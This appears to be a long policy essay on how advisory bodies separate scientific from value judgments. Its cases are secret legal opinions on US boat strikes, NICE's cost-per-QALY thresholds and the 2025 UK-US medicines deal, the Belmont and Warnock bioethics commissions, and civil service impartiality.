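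The best-view standard is a poor safeguard against this problem. If the client decides whether an armed conflict exists, a lawyer can reason carefully about what the law permits in one and still give the client whatever it wants. Just Security made a similar criticism of the office's opinion on the US operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, finding that the office had relied heavily on the US president's determinations of both fact and law. Critics could make that argument because the administration had released the opinion within days, although with heavy redactions (Pompilio, 2026, *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela*).

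Critics of the boat strikes had to rely on descriptions of the legal reasoning behind them. Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, said in comments to CNN, republished by KION, that the reported reasoning would let a president use lethal force against any group that smuggled drugs into the country. Just Security published other lawyers' version of the advice they believed a military lawyer should have given before the first strike. These critics supplied some of the missing opposition, but they could not respond to the government's actual arguments because they had not read them.

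On 30 September 2026 federal judge Paul Engelmayer ordered the government to give him the opinion within two weeks so that he could decide whether to release it. By then the boat strikes had killed 234 people (Klasfeld, *Judge orders Trump DOJ to produce boat strikes memo*, 2026). The ACLU, a civil liberties group among the organisations suing for the document, reported in *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo* (2026) that Engelmayer found strong evidence that the Defense Department had treated the opinion as its "working law". He rejected two of the government's grounds for secrecy, but asked for more information before ruling on whether the opinion was protected as confidential advice to the president.

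Even if he released it, his ruling would concern secrecy and not whether the strikes were legal. In *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea* (2026), Melissa Bert, a retired Coast Guard rear admiral, wants Congress to end the strikes through the annual defence bill, which would not depend on the courts.

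## NICE: separating scientific from social value judgments

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) tries to separate its scientific judgments from its social ones, and to settle many of the social ones in advance through general rules. A legal opinion, by contrast, combines all its authors' judgments into one answer.

NICE advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on which treatments are worth their cost. In a technology appraisal, an independent committee compares a new medicine with existing care, and if the committee recommends it, the NHS normally has to fund it. According to NICE (2025), committees recommend 91% of the medicines they evaluate, or around 70 a year. NICE can reject a medicine even if it works. *NICE rejects long-acting HIV prevention treatment lenacapavir for NHS use* (Bone, 2026) describes draft guidance on a twice-yearly injection. NICE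 accepted that the injection prevents HIV better than the existing pills, but did not consider it cost-effective.

### From QALYs to a recommendation

To calculate QALYs, analysts multiply the years patients live by a weight for their quality of life, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. Suppose patients on existing care live for four years at a weight of 0.5, and a new drug raises the weight to 0.7 without lengthening their lives.

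existing care = 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 QALYs

new drug = 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 QALYs

The drug adds 0.8 QALYs. If it costs £40,000 more than existing care, the cost per QALY is £40,000 / 0.8, or £50,000.

The committee then compares this figure with a threshold. For more than 20 years, the standard range was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. As DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026) explains, a medicine had to cost less than £20,000 per QALY to be routinely recommended. Between £20,000 and £30,000, the committee also considered other factors, such as how uncertain the evidence was. Above £30,000, the medicine did not count as cost-effective, so the drug in the example would fail.

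Since 2022, however, NICE has given extra weight to treatments for severe diseases. With the highest weight, 1.7, the same drug counts as adding 0.8 × 1.7, or 1.36 QALYs. The cost falls to about £29,400 per QALY, just inside the old range. The recommendation can change even though the evidence about the drug has not, because NICE has judged that health gains matter more for people who are very ill.

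NICE also makes an exception for ultra-rare diseases, for which it uses a range of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY. It justifies this by the difficulty of developing medicines and gathering evidence for very few patients.

### Two kinds of judgment

NICE published "Social value judgements", a guide for its committees, in 2005 and a second edition in 2008. Scientific value judgments concern the quality and meaning of evidence. If a trial lasted two years, the committee has to judge whether the benefit will continue into a third. Social value judgments concern what society owes to whom, for example whether a year of life should count for more if it goes to a child. According to Hospital Healthcare Europe, NICE asked in the draft second edition whether social background or lifestyle should ever influence a decision.

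Separating scientific from social value judgments has practical advantages. A committee of doctors and economists is well qualified to interpret a trial but has no special authority on what a child's life is worth compared with a pensioner's. A general rule also makes it harder for a committee to favour patients backed by a persuasive charity.

### The Citizens Council

NICE set up the Citizens Council in 2002 to learn what the public thought about the social questions. Recruiters chose its 30 members to reflect the adult population of England and Wales. People who worked for the NHS or the drug industry could not join. Members served for up to three years and met for a few days at a time to hear from experts and discuss a question from NICE. The questions were general, such as whether age should affect decisions and whether very rare diseases justified higher spending.

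The council's advice was not binding. NICE's board assessed each report and decided how to use the findings, according to iDSI's *The NICE Citizens Council* (2016). The board largely followed the council on age. Under the 2008 guide, committees could consider age when it affected how well a treatment worked, but not as a measure of a patient's worth.

Most council members wanted NICE to allow, in exceptional cases, for the "rule of rescue", the impulse to save an identifiable person in immediate danger whatever the cost. The board refused to adopt a separate rule because the money would come from the care of unidentified patients who have no one to argue for them. In 2008 most council members also wanted NICE to take the severity of a disease into account. NICE introduced a special allowance for end-of-life treatments soon afterwards, but did not adopt general severity weights until 2022.

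NICE had a good argument about rescue, and 30 people cannot settle a moral question for a whole country. But a board that can accept or reject the public's answer still makes the social value judgment itself. NICE also chose the questions, asking the council when committees should go above the threshold but not what the threshold should be.

In 2020 NICE replaced the guide with a shorter set of principles, which it said did not signal a departure from its existing methods. *Our principles* asks committees to balance the most overall benefit for the greatest number against fairness and respect for individual choice. Few people would object to that, but it gives committees little help when these aims conflict.

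### What the published reasoning shows

For each appraisal, NICE publishes the evidence and an account of the committee's reasoning. *NICE's social value judgements (SVJ) about equity in health and health care* (Shah, Cookson and colleagues, 2012) reviewed these accounts together with NICE's general guidance and found that NICE's judgments about fairness were less specific and less systematic than its judgments about cost-effectiveness. NICE had developed its fairness judgments case by case, drawing on its committees' experience.

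Outsiders can also compare the stated rules with the decisions. Helen Dakin and colleagues did this in 2015 and found that cost per QALY alone correctly predicted 82% of NICE's past decisions. They estimated that a treatment costing £40,000 per QALY had an even chance of rejection, so the committees were more generous than the official range, which stopped at £30,000.

Published reasoning is weaker evidence of why a committee decided as it did. Committees hold part of their discussion in private, and the document presents an agreed position, so readers may not learn that several members disagreed or which argument changed their minds. A committee moved by a patient's testimony could describe its decision as a response to uncertain evidence. NICE also removes confidential prices from the documents, so outsiders often cannot repeat the final calculation.

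### Values inside the QALY

NICE's separation works well for questions such as whether lifestyle should count, but less well for the QALY, which looks like a scientific measurement yet depends on several social value judgments.

Disabled people and their advocates have long objected that QALYs undervalue their lives. Suppose a treatment lets two people live ten years longer. If one will be in full health and the other has a permanent disability with a quality-of-life weight of 0.6, the first gains ten QALYs and the second gains six. NICE appraises treatments for groups of patients and does not choose between individuals, but a life-saving treatment for a group with a lasting disability can still look like worse value for this reason.

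Without further adjustment, ten extra years for one person count the same as one extra year for each of ten people. A QALY also counts the same whether it goes to someone who has been ill since childhood or someone who has rarely been ill. The severity weights partly correct for this, but they involve choices of their own. A disease gets the 1.7 weight if it makes patients lose at least 18 future QALYs or at least 95% of the QALYs they could otherwise expect. An 85-year-old can never lose 18 QALYs, so they can qualify only under the second test. NICE also chose the weights so that they would cost about as much overall as the end-of-life allowance they replaced, so they reflect a budget as well as a view about severity.

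Patients describe their mobility, pain, anxiety and so on in a questionnaire, and analysts convert the answers into quality-of-life weights using a survey in which members of the public judged how bad various states of health would be. Asking the public is reasonable, since taxpayers fund the NHS. But people who live with a condition often rate their lives higher than others imagine, so deciding whom to ask is a value judgment that affects the result.

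In 2026 NICE adopted new weights for valuing quality of life, replacing ones based on data from the 1990s. NICE's *Changes to cost effectiveness threshold* (2025) describes a survey of 1,200 people. Cross, Claxton and Hill expect the change to raise the measured benefits of new medicines (*Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals*). Writing for the drug industry's trade body, Lamb warns that the change could restrict access to medicines that improve patients' lives without extending them (*NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, 2026).

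Both could be right. Suppose the value of a state of poor health rises from 0.5 to 0.6 in the new survey, and the value of a better state rises from 0.8 to 0.85. Two more years in poor health now count as 1.2 QALYs instead of 1.0, so a drug that prolongs life looks better. A year in the better state instead of the poor one now adds 0.25 QALYs instead of 0.3, so a drug that only relieves symptoms looks worse.

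### What the NHS gives up

NICE's cost-effectiveness threshold combines a scientific judgment with a social one. If the NHS has a fixed budget, money for a new drug comes from other care. How much health that care would have produced is a scientific question, but whether there is a good reason to buy the drug even if it would produce less health is a social one.

Karl Claxton, a health economist at the University of York who once sat on NICE's appraisal committee, has led much of the research on the scientific question. His group compares areas of England that spend different amounts on health care, adjusts for differences in need, and estimates how spending affects deaths and illness. In 2015, they estimated that ordinary NHS spending produces one QALY for every £13,000 or just under. According to *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?*, a 2026 critique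 of Claxton's later work, the group's estimates have ranged from about £6,000 to £13,000, while the health department uses £15,000.

At £15,000 per QALY, the £40,000 in the earlier example would buy about 2.7 QALYs elsewhere in the NHS, compared with 0.8 from the drug. Someone who approved the drug would have to value its patients' health more than three times as highly as that of the people who lose care. The severity weight of 1.7 does not justify that, and some of the people who lose care may be just as ill.

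Cross and colleagues cite an estimate that medicines NICE recommended from 2000 to 2020 produced 3.75 million healthy years of life, while the same money could have produced five million. If that is right, the old threshold was already too high for a service that aimed only to maximise health.

Andrew Dillon, NICE's chief executive in 2015, replied that a threshold of £13,000 would shut most new treatments out of the NHS. This is a serious practical objection, but it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong. More recently, NICE (2026) argued in its annual report that the choice is not its own to make, stating that government should determine health spending and that the thresholds are "the manifestation of that choice".

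Other approaches support a higher threshold. The Treasury values a QALY at about £70,000 when it appraises public projects, based on what people would pay for better health. That figure could justify a larger NHS budget, but it doesn't show that new drugs are the best use of the present one.

### The 2025 medicines deal

On 1 December 2025 the British government announced a deal with the United States. Britain would raise NICE's standard range to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY, and drug companies would pay smaller rebates to the NHS. In return, British medicines would enter the United States without tariffs for at least three years. USTR's *U.S.-UK Pharma Pricing Arrangement* (2026), the text of the deal, states that every country must pay its "fair share" of the cost of developing medicines. That is a value judgment about fairness between countries, whereas NICE's guidance had been about fairness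 between patients.

Ministers had agreed to a change they had no legal power to order, as health minister Merron acknowledged in a written answer to Parliament, *Prescription Drugs* (2026). They therefore amended NICE's regulations so that they could set the threshold, and removed NICE's duty to consult the public when ministers set it. In *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026), the Department of Health and Social Care called the threshold "a matter of public policy" and promised that NICE would keep control of its other methods.

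The department had received 203 responses to its proposals. Of these, 57% disagreed with limiting the new power to the standard threshold, but for conflicting reasons. Many opposed giving ministers any such power, while some businesses wanted ministers to control more of NICE's methods. Opposition to dropping the duty to consult was clearer, at 76%.

The regulations took effect on 24 March 2026. UK Parliament's *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026) records that two parliamentary committees criticised them, one for the lack of information about their purpose and the other for an unusual or unexpected use of the government's powers. Motions against the regulations lapsed when the parliamentary session ended, and NICE has used the higher range since April.

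Elected ministers have a better claim than NICE to decide how much the country spends on new medicines, but they published less of their reasoning than a NICE committee would have to. In a written answer, another minister refused to release the impact assessment or the modelling because they contained commercially sensitive information (Ahmed, 2026, *Drugs*). The public therefore can't tell what ministers expected patients to lose, or how they weighed that loss against exports. In *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*, the health economics research group OHE welcomed the increase but questioned what evidence supported the new range.

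In July 2026 Cross, Claxton and Hill estimated in the BMJ, a medical journal, that the deal would cost the NHS in England £44.7 billion by the end of 2036 and cause about 229,000 additional deaths by diverting money from other care. The government had already disputed Claxton's calculations, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026), and said the deal would not take essential funding from frontline services.

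The 2026 critique makes a stronger reply by pointing out that the BMJ estimate gives no value to the medicines the money will buy, or to the lower prices the NHS will pay once their patents expire. It also applies the same method to recent pay rises for hospital doctors and arrives at 110,000 to 130,000 deaths. This comparison shows how alarming almost any large expense can look if analysts count only what it displaces. It doesn't refute the method, because pay rises also displace other spending.

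The 229,000 figure is therefore an estimate of the harm before subtracting any benefit. The benefit may be small, since NICE expects to recommend only three to five more medicines a year, and much of the extra money will go on higher prices for medicines that patients would have received anyway. The benefit would be larger if companies would have stopped launching drugs in Britain without the deal. AstraZeneca paused a £200 million expansion in Cambridge in 2025. After the deal, it announced £300 million of investment, which its chief executive credited to the new pricing. This is some evidence that prices affect investment, though a company seeking higher prices has an incentive to stress the connection.

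By September 2026, NICE had approved the breast cancer drug Enhertu for a group of patients who had waited two years. *MPs seek probe into UK-US pharma deal's impact on NHS* (pharmaphorum, 2026) attributes the approval to the higher threshold. NICE had earlier rejected the drug after giving the disease a severity weight of 1.2 rather than 1.7, so a different social value judgment might have helped these patients sooner.

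That month the chairs of six parliamentary committees asked the National Audit Office, which checks government spending, to investigate the deal. Campaigners had also gone to court over it by May (Dearden 2026, *The US pharma deal is a crime against UK healthcare*). In November the drug industry's trade body estimated that 15,000 patients a year could benefit from the higher threshold (Marshall 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). No one can identify the patients who lose out, because no one knows which operations or GP appointments the NHS would otherwise have funded.

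## National bioethics commissions: open moral recommendations

A national bioethics commission gives its own moral opinion, whereas NICE asked its Citizens Council for moral opinions and then decided which to adopt. A government asks the commission what doctors and researchers should be allowed to do, and the commission gives an answer and its reasons. It has less need than a budget office to hide a value judgment in a technical convention, but people can still ask who chose its members and why anyone should follow their advice.

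### The Belmont principles

In 1974 the US Congress created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research. Two years earlier, the public had learned that government researchers in Tuskegee, Alabama, had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to study the disease. Congress told the 11 commissioners to recommend rules for research on groups such as children and prisoners, and to identify the basic ethical principles that research on people should follow.

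The commissioners discussed principles at a retreat at Belmont House, Maryland, in February 1976. *The creation of the Belmont Report and its effect on ethical principles* (Nagai, Nakazawa and Akabayashi, 2022) recounts that one commissioner proposed seven, staff philosopher Stephen Toulmin added an eighth, and another commissioner condensed them to three, which in their final versions were respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Respect for persons mainly requires informed consent, and beneficence requires researchers to weigh risks against benefits. Justice governs who is chosen as a subject, so that poor patients don't bear the risks of research that mostly helps richer ones.

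The commissioners agreed on these words before they agreed on what the words meant. Tom Beauchamp, the philosopher hired to write the report, asked the staff director to explain the three principles. In *Tom Beauchamp*, a 2004 interview by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), he recalls the director replying, "I'm really not sure and I'm not sure the Commission is sure". The commissioners found his draft too philosophical and had him take out Kant and Mill.

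The commissioners found it easier to agree on what to recommend than on why. Toulmin wrote in 1981 that they usually agreed even on the details, but that Catholics gave Catholic reasons and humanists gave humanist ones. *The Value of Consensus* (Benjamin, 1995) quotes Toulmin's conclusion that "they could not agree why they agreed about it". Albert Jonsen, a commissioner who was a Catholic priest at the time, gave a similar account to a later commission. In *The Birth of the Belmont Report*, he says that his colleagues believed in principles but "worked as casuists", meaning that they reasoned from particular cases.

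The hardest case was risky research on children who would not benefit from it but whose participation might help stop an epidemic such as polio. The principles seemed to forbid such research, but the commissioners were unwilling to rule it out. In HHS's *Albert Jonsen*, another of the 2004 interviews, Jonsen says they concluded that someone would have to judge the risks and urgency when the situation arose.

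Benjamin calls agreement of this kind an overlapping consensus, a term he takes from Rawls. Such a consensus is a good basis for public rules, because a recommendation people can reach from several moral outlooks does not depend on any one of them being right. But it gives less guidance on new cases, since people who agreed for different reasons may apply the rule differently.

### Britain's 14-day limit

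In July 1982, four years after the birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), the British government asked a committee to recommend policies on fertility treatment and embryo research. The philosopher Mary Warnock chaired it, and its 16 members included doctors, lawyers, social workers, a theologian and an embryologist. Their conclusions appeared in the Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984), usually called the Warnock Report.

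The committee declined to say when life or personhood begins. It thought such questions looked factual but also involved moral judgments, so it asked instead how people ought to treat an embryo. Most members concluded that an embryo deserves some legal protection, though less than a child or an adult, and that scientists should be able to study embryos under licence for a limited time.

The members admitted that development is continuous and that no single stage is biologically decisive, but they still wanted a precise limit "in order to allay public anxiety". Those who gave evidence had suggested several possible limits.

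| Proposed limit after fertilisation | What happens around then | Who favoured it |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 days | The embryo begins to implant in the womb | Some groups |
| 11–13 days | Implantation ends | Medical Research Council, Royal College of Physicians |
| 14 days | The primitive streak is about to appear | British Medical Association |
| 17 days | Early neural development begins | Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists |
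| A few days before day 22 or 23 | The neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, is about to start closing | People who thought only the capacity for pain mattered |

The committee chose 14 days, just before the primitive streak appears. Most authorities date this thickening of cells to about day 15, and the committee took it to mark the start of an embryo's individual development. It is also the last stage at which an embryo can form identical twins, so before then it is hard to call the embryo one particular individual. The committee used biology to set the date, but its choice of individuality over implantation or pain as the criterion was a value judgment.

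Seven members dissented from part of this. Three opposed all experiments on embryos because they thought it wrong to create something that could become a person and then destroy it. The other four accepted research on embryos left over from IVF but opposed creating embryos for research. They argued that creating an embryo with no chance of implantation was inconsistent with giving it a special status. The majority replied that a leftover embryo has no chance of implantation either. Since the first three also opposed creating embryos for research, only nine of the 16 members supported allowing it. A unanimous report would have hidden how close the committee came to recommending the opposite.

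Members of Parliament could therefore argue with the reasoning as well as the result. In a House of Lords debate that autumn, recorded in UK Parliament's *Human Fertilisation Warnock Report*, the Marquess of Reading insisted that the morality of experiments depended on what an embryo is, a question the committee had tried to avoid. Parliament adopted the limit anyway in 1990 and, as Warnock later explained, made it a crime to keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for longer. A US government report had already proposed the limit in 1979, according to the Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies*, but it never became US law. Many other countries adopted some version of it.

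The 14-day limit probably lasted partly because it was a compromise that gave each side something, and partly because inspectors can check it by counting days. But it also hardly restricted scientists. Greely (2022) points out in *The 14-Day Embryo Rule* that for most of that time, nobody could keep a human embryo alive outside the body for more than about seven days. The fact that the limit lasted is therefore weak evidence that it settled the moral disagreement.

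Several laboratories have now kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days, and pressure to change the law has grown. Britain's fertility regulator recommended a limit of 28 days in 2024, according to PET's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, recommended 30 days, so that scientists could study how the neural tube closes and how organs begin to form. It expects this research to improve IVF and reduce miscarriages. Under its proposal, the regulator would enforce a separate limit for each project that went beyond 14 days. The council drew on a public dialogue whose participants wanted a clear legal limit and strong oversight (Sciencewise, *14-day Rule for Human Embryo Research*, 2025).

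These arguments depend less on what an embryo is than on what scientists could learn from it. Greely would explicitly set the limit by when embryos are crucial for research. He puts this at the first four or five weeks, because embryos of that age are very hard to obtain from miscarriages and abortions. Such a limit is weak because it could move again whenever older embryos became useful. In 1984, the three members who opposed all research predicted that time limits would erode. Supporters of a change can reply that the existing limit has been law for 36 years and that only Parliament can move it.

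### The dispute over the President's Council

George W. Bush set up the President's Council on Bioethics in 2001, with the ethicist Leon Kass as chairman. Reason's *Tallying the New Bioethics Council* reported that Kass had selected the other 17 members and asked whether he had stacked the council. In 2002 ten members favoured a four-year moratorium on cloning embryos for research, and seven wanted to allow such cloning under regulation, according to Reason's *Prez Stacks Bioethics Council Further*.

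In February 2004 two of those seven, the cell biologist Elizabeth Blackburn and the ethicist William May, lost their seats. Bush appointed three new members. The Advocate (2004) reported that one of them, Peter Lawler, wanted to make abortion illegal, and that another, Diana Schaub, had called research on embryonic cells "evil". Blackburn accused Bush of "stacking the council with the compliant".

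Kass replied in the Washington Post with *We Don't Play Politics with Science* (2004), which called the charges of stacking "malicious and false" and pointed out that the council's cloning report had made a strong case for each side. Reason's *Bioethics Blast from the Past* recalls that he also denied that Blackburn's replacement had anything to do with her opinions, and said the views of the remaining members would confirm this. According to *Membership shifts for bioethics council* (2004), he said the council also needed a neurosurgeon for its coming work on the brain. The third new member, Ben Carson, was a neurosurgeon. A defender of the council wrote in the Washington Examiner's *The Politics of Bioethics* that May had talked of serving for only two years and would stay on as a consultant. May reportedly disputed Kass's claim that he had asked to leave.

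Kass had a point, since the other five supporters of regulated research kept their seats. But the need for a neurosurgeon explains only one of the three appointments, and does not explain why a cell biologist had to leave. If all three newcomers had joined the majority, the 2002 vote would have been 13 to 5 instead of 10 to 7. This shows how easily whoever appoints a commission can change its moral advice, though it doesn't prove anyone's motive. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *President's Council on Bioethics* cites the federal law on advisory committees, which requires balanced membership and protection from improper influence by those who appoint them.

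Blackburn and the biologist Janet Rowley made a different complaint. They accused Kass of having "skewed scientific facts" for a political cause, according to California Healthline's *Two Scientists Say President’s Council on Bioethics Skews Research for Political Reasons*. Rowley's support made the charge more credible because, unlike Blackburn, she was still on the council. If they were right, the council's openness about its moral views did not prevent bias in its account of the evidence.

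### Do ethicists know better?

Kass also argued that earlier commissions had relied too much on professional ethicists. In *Reflections on Public Bioethics* (2005), he called his own group "a Council on bioethics, not a Council of bioethicists". He thought academic bioethicists shared scientists' outlook and would approve almost anything scientists proposed "after a suitable amount of hand-wringing". The Belmont commission is a counterexample, since it put the consent of research subjects ahead of scientific progress. But Kass was right that a panel of professors may leave out views that are common among voters.

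Peter Singer argued in 1972 that people trained in moral argument, with time to gather the facts and think, are more likely than others to reach sound moral conclusions. Nobody can check this claim the way Mandel and Barnes checked intelligence forecasts, because no later event shows whether an ethicist was right about embryos. Equally well-trained ethicists also reach opposite conclusions.

The claim that ethicists reason more carefully is easier to defend. They can notice, for example, that someone who accepts research on leftover embryos but not on specially created ones needs to explain why an embryo's origin matters. Readers can check such reasoning without trusting the ethicist's conclusion. Warnock's committee took a similar view of its own work, basing it on argument while accepting that "matters of ultimate value are not susceptible of proof".

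A commission may also deserve attention because it represents many views. Benjamin accepts that agreement alone does not make a position right, but he thinks informed, unforced agreement in a conscientious and well-constituted group is likely to respect every reasonable position. A critic of Kass's council would say it was not well constituted. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan told The Progressive's *Bioethics Bush Style* that it was "way tilted to the right" and argued from a perspective most Americans did not share. Kass answered that it was the most intellectually and ethnically diverse bioethics body ever. Both could be true, because a group with many views can still have a majority that the public would not have chosen.

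### Safeguards for open moral advice

To guard against the charge that they are imposing their own morality, commissions have mixed memberships and take evidence from outsiders. Warnock's committee received 695 letters and submissions from the public as well as evidence from many organisations, though it regretted hearing from too few minority groups. Kass's council also published transcripts of its meetings, so people could compare what members had said with newspaper accounts of their quarrels.

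Commissions differ most over whether to publish disagreement. Morris Abram, who chaired a US presidential commission in the early 1980s, and the lawyer Susan Wolf argued that a commission has only the power of persuasion and so needs to be nearly unanimous. Benjamin illustrates a possible drawback of this approach with Abram's own commission, which could not agree that people have a right to health care and so wrote that society has an obligation to provide access to it. One critic, Ronald Bayer, thought this deprived poor patients of the most powerful language for making their claims. Another, Baruch Brody, wanted the commission to set out rival theories of justice and ask the public to choose.

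The German Ethics Council, which advises the federal parliament and government, lets members publish dissenting views. In 2011, 13 members supported limited genetic testing of IVF embryos and 11 wanted a ban. The council published both positions, and parliament chose limited testing. Such a report is less persuasive than a unanimous one, but it lets legislators see which value judgments they are accepting. However, they may ignore advice that doesn't clearly favor one option. Kass found that busy officials would not read long reports that made no specific recommendations.

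The strongest safeguard is that elected politicians can reject a commission's recommendations. Congress did not act on those in the council's cloning report, and Kass admitted in 2005 that his council had so far shown "no demonstrable effect" on specific policies. The Belmont commission was in a stronger position because, by Beauchamp's account, the government had to turn the commission's detailed recommendations into rules or explain why it would not. This puts some pressure on the government to answer the commission's argument but leaves the decision with the government.

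### Influence, and histories written by participants

Nagai and colleagues tested the common belief that the Belmont Report shaped US research rules. The government had issued its basic policy in May 1974, before the commission that wrote the report existed. They found that the report did not affect the basic sections of the 1981 revision, but that its principles clearly influenced later rules on gene therapy trials. The report's creators disagreed about its influence. Jonsen and Toulmin thought it had affected federal regulations, while Beauchamp and several others saw it more as a general moral framework. Jonsen also recalled meeting a group of research review board members, many of whom knew the regulations but nothing about Belmont.

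Participants wrote much of this history, and their memories can be unreliable. In the 2004 interviews, Jonsen remembered a final edit at his home in San Francisco with Toulmin and several others, but not Beauchamp. Beauchamp remembered one in a government meeting room with only Jonsen and Toulmin. Both meetings may have happened, but each man described his as the last important one.

Such histories are still the best source for private conversations, such as the one in which Beauchamp learned that nobody was sure what the principles meant. They are much weaker evidence of influence, because their authors have reason to remember their work as important and cannot know what regulators would have done without it. Documents can partly correct for these problems. Beauchamp estimated that the commission's recorded discussions of the Belmont Report fill fewer than 100 pages, which suggests that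 much of the work happened elsewhere. For Britain, *Ethics, embryos and evidence* (Hammond Browning, 2015) re-examines the evidence behind the Warnock committee's recommendations on embryo research.

In the United States, Barack Obama replaced Kass's former council with a new commission, which finished its work in 2017. Neither Donald Trump in his first term nor Joe Biden appointed another. Germany and France have permanent national ethics councils, and France is preparing to revise its bioethics law. *Embryo research and stem cells in France* (Willows, 2026) considers what the revision could mean for research on embryos, stem cells and the embryo-like structures that scientists grow from them.

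## Civil servants: impartiality rules and studies of officials

Career civil servants advise ministers in private and don't share their political opinions publicly, whereas a bioethics commission publishes its moral conclusions and the names of the people who reached them.

### The bargain behind impartiality

In Britain and many other countries, this discretion is part of a bargain. Officials give frank advice in private, work equally hard for whichever party wins an election, and stay out of party politics. In return, they keep their jobs when the government changes, and ministers take the public blame for decisions. Ministers would be reluctant to keep officials who had publicly attacked their policies, and officials would have a reason to soften unwelcome advice if they could lose their jobs over it.

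People usually trace the British version of this bargain to an 1854 report by Stafford Northcote, a politician, and Charles Trevelyan, a Treasury official. At the time, many people got government jobs through family or political connections, and Northcote and Trevelyan complained that the service attracted "the unambitious, and the indolent or incapable". They proposed competitive examinations and promotion on merit. They also wanted permanent officials who could "advise, assist, and, to some extent, influence" ministers as well as obey them.

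According to the UK Civil Service's *Timeless values in an age of change* (2015), examinations did not become the main way into the service for another 15 years. The 1854 report was mostly about hiring competent people, but permanent jobs also created a need for impartiality, because someone who spends a whole career in government will probably have to serve more than one party.

The Civil Service Code now sets out four values, which the UK Civil Service's *Working for the Civil Service* defines roughly as follows:

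- Integrity means putting the obligations of public service above your own interests.
- Honesty means being truthful and open.
- Objectivity means basing advice and decisions on rigorous analysis of the evidence.
- Impartiality means acting solely on the merits of the case and serving governments of different parties equally well.

An earlier version of the code, published by the rail regulator ORR, also forbids officials to "ignore inconvenient facts" or frustrate a policy once ministers have decided on it. An official who thinks a new railway is a waste of money should therefore tell the minister so, then help build it if the minister goes ahead.

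### Loyalty to whoever governs

The *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* requires civil servants to assist the government of the day "whatever its political complexion", which is different from balancing viewpoints. Suppose a Labour government wants to raise the minimum wage. Officials may warn ministers privately about job losses, but they will also design the policy, draft the speech announcing it and prepare answers to the opposition's objections. If a Conservative government later freezes the minimum wage, the same officials will write the case for freezing it. They treat the parties equally over time but help only one side at any given moment, whereas CBO serves both parties at once.

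The Act also makes an exception for special advisers, whom ministers appoint personally. The code need not require them to be objective or impartial. This helps separate value judgments from the rest of the advice, since ministers can get party-political advice from openly partisan advisers without having to ask career officials.

Officials who are loyal to whoever governs know whose values they should use. But this loyalty offers little protection to people whose interests no minister cares about. The public also rarely sees what officials advised, so a minister who ignores a warning about job losses may never have to explain why.

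### Neutral competence and responsiveness

In 1956 the political scientist Herbert Kaufman used the term "neutral competence" for the ability to do the government's work expertly and by objective standards, regardless of party loyalties. The main rival ideal is responsiveness, meaning that officials should actively pursue the goals of elected leaders.

The best argument for neutral competence is that leaders of every party need people who know how things work and can safely tell them when a plan will fail. In a lawsuit, a group of public employees argues that presidents could do little of what they promised without career staff (complaint published by Democracy Forward, 2026). Mass replacement after each election would also destroy knowledge that takes years to acquire.

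Supporters of responsiveness reply that voters chose the president or the minister, not the officials, so an official who delays a policy out of dislike for it overrides the election. They add that secure employment makes this hard to stop. Dominic Raab, Britain's former deputy prime minister, complained that a "very small minority of very activist civil servants" had blocked reforms they didn't like, according to PoliticsHome (2024). Raab had just resigned after an independent report found that he had been "intimidating" towards some officials, so he had a reason to blame them. But his complaint would be serious if it were true, because the code forbids this behaviour.

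Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, tested whether officials work less well for leaders they oppose. They matched the personnel records of US federal employees from 1997 to 2019 with voter registration data. Career civil servants, unlike political appointees, stayed on when the president changed, so at any time many of them were working for a president of the other party. In an earlier version of the study, Spenkuch and colleagues found that Democrats were the largest group in the civil service, especially in senior posts. Employees' measurable characteristics explained most of the partisan difference in promotion, which makes political favouritism a less likely cause.

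To measure performance, the researchers looked at procurement officers, who oversee government contracts. Each contract has a planned cost and end date, so they could measure how far it overran. They compared the same officer under presidents of both parties, so a difference in skill between Democrats and Republicans can't explain the result. When the president was from the other party, an officer's cost overruns were 8% higher than the average overrun. For example, if the average overrun were $100,000, that officer's would be about $108,000.

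The officers did not change how they chose contractors or what types of contract they used, and staff surveys pointed to lower morale. This looks more like a loss of enthusiasm than sabotage. The result supports the claim that officials' politics affect their work, but the effect is fairly small. Party registration is also a rough measure of someone's views, and managing a contract is different from advising a minister. Bias is harder to measure in a briefing because there is no planned cost to compare it with.

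### Schedule Policy/Career

The Trump administration has used the argument for responsiveness to justify weakening job protection for some career officials. In October 2020, Trump created a category of federal jobs called Schedule F. Biden abolished it, and Trump revived it in January 2025 as Schedule Policy/Career. It covers career posts of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating" character. People in these posts can no longer appeal to an independent body if they are dismissed (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Order Makes It Easier to Fire Agency Staffers At Will*).

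The government's personnel office issued the final rule in February 2026. About 94% of public comments on the proposal opposed it, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026). That is weak evidence of public opinion, since people with something to lose are more likely to comment.

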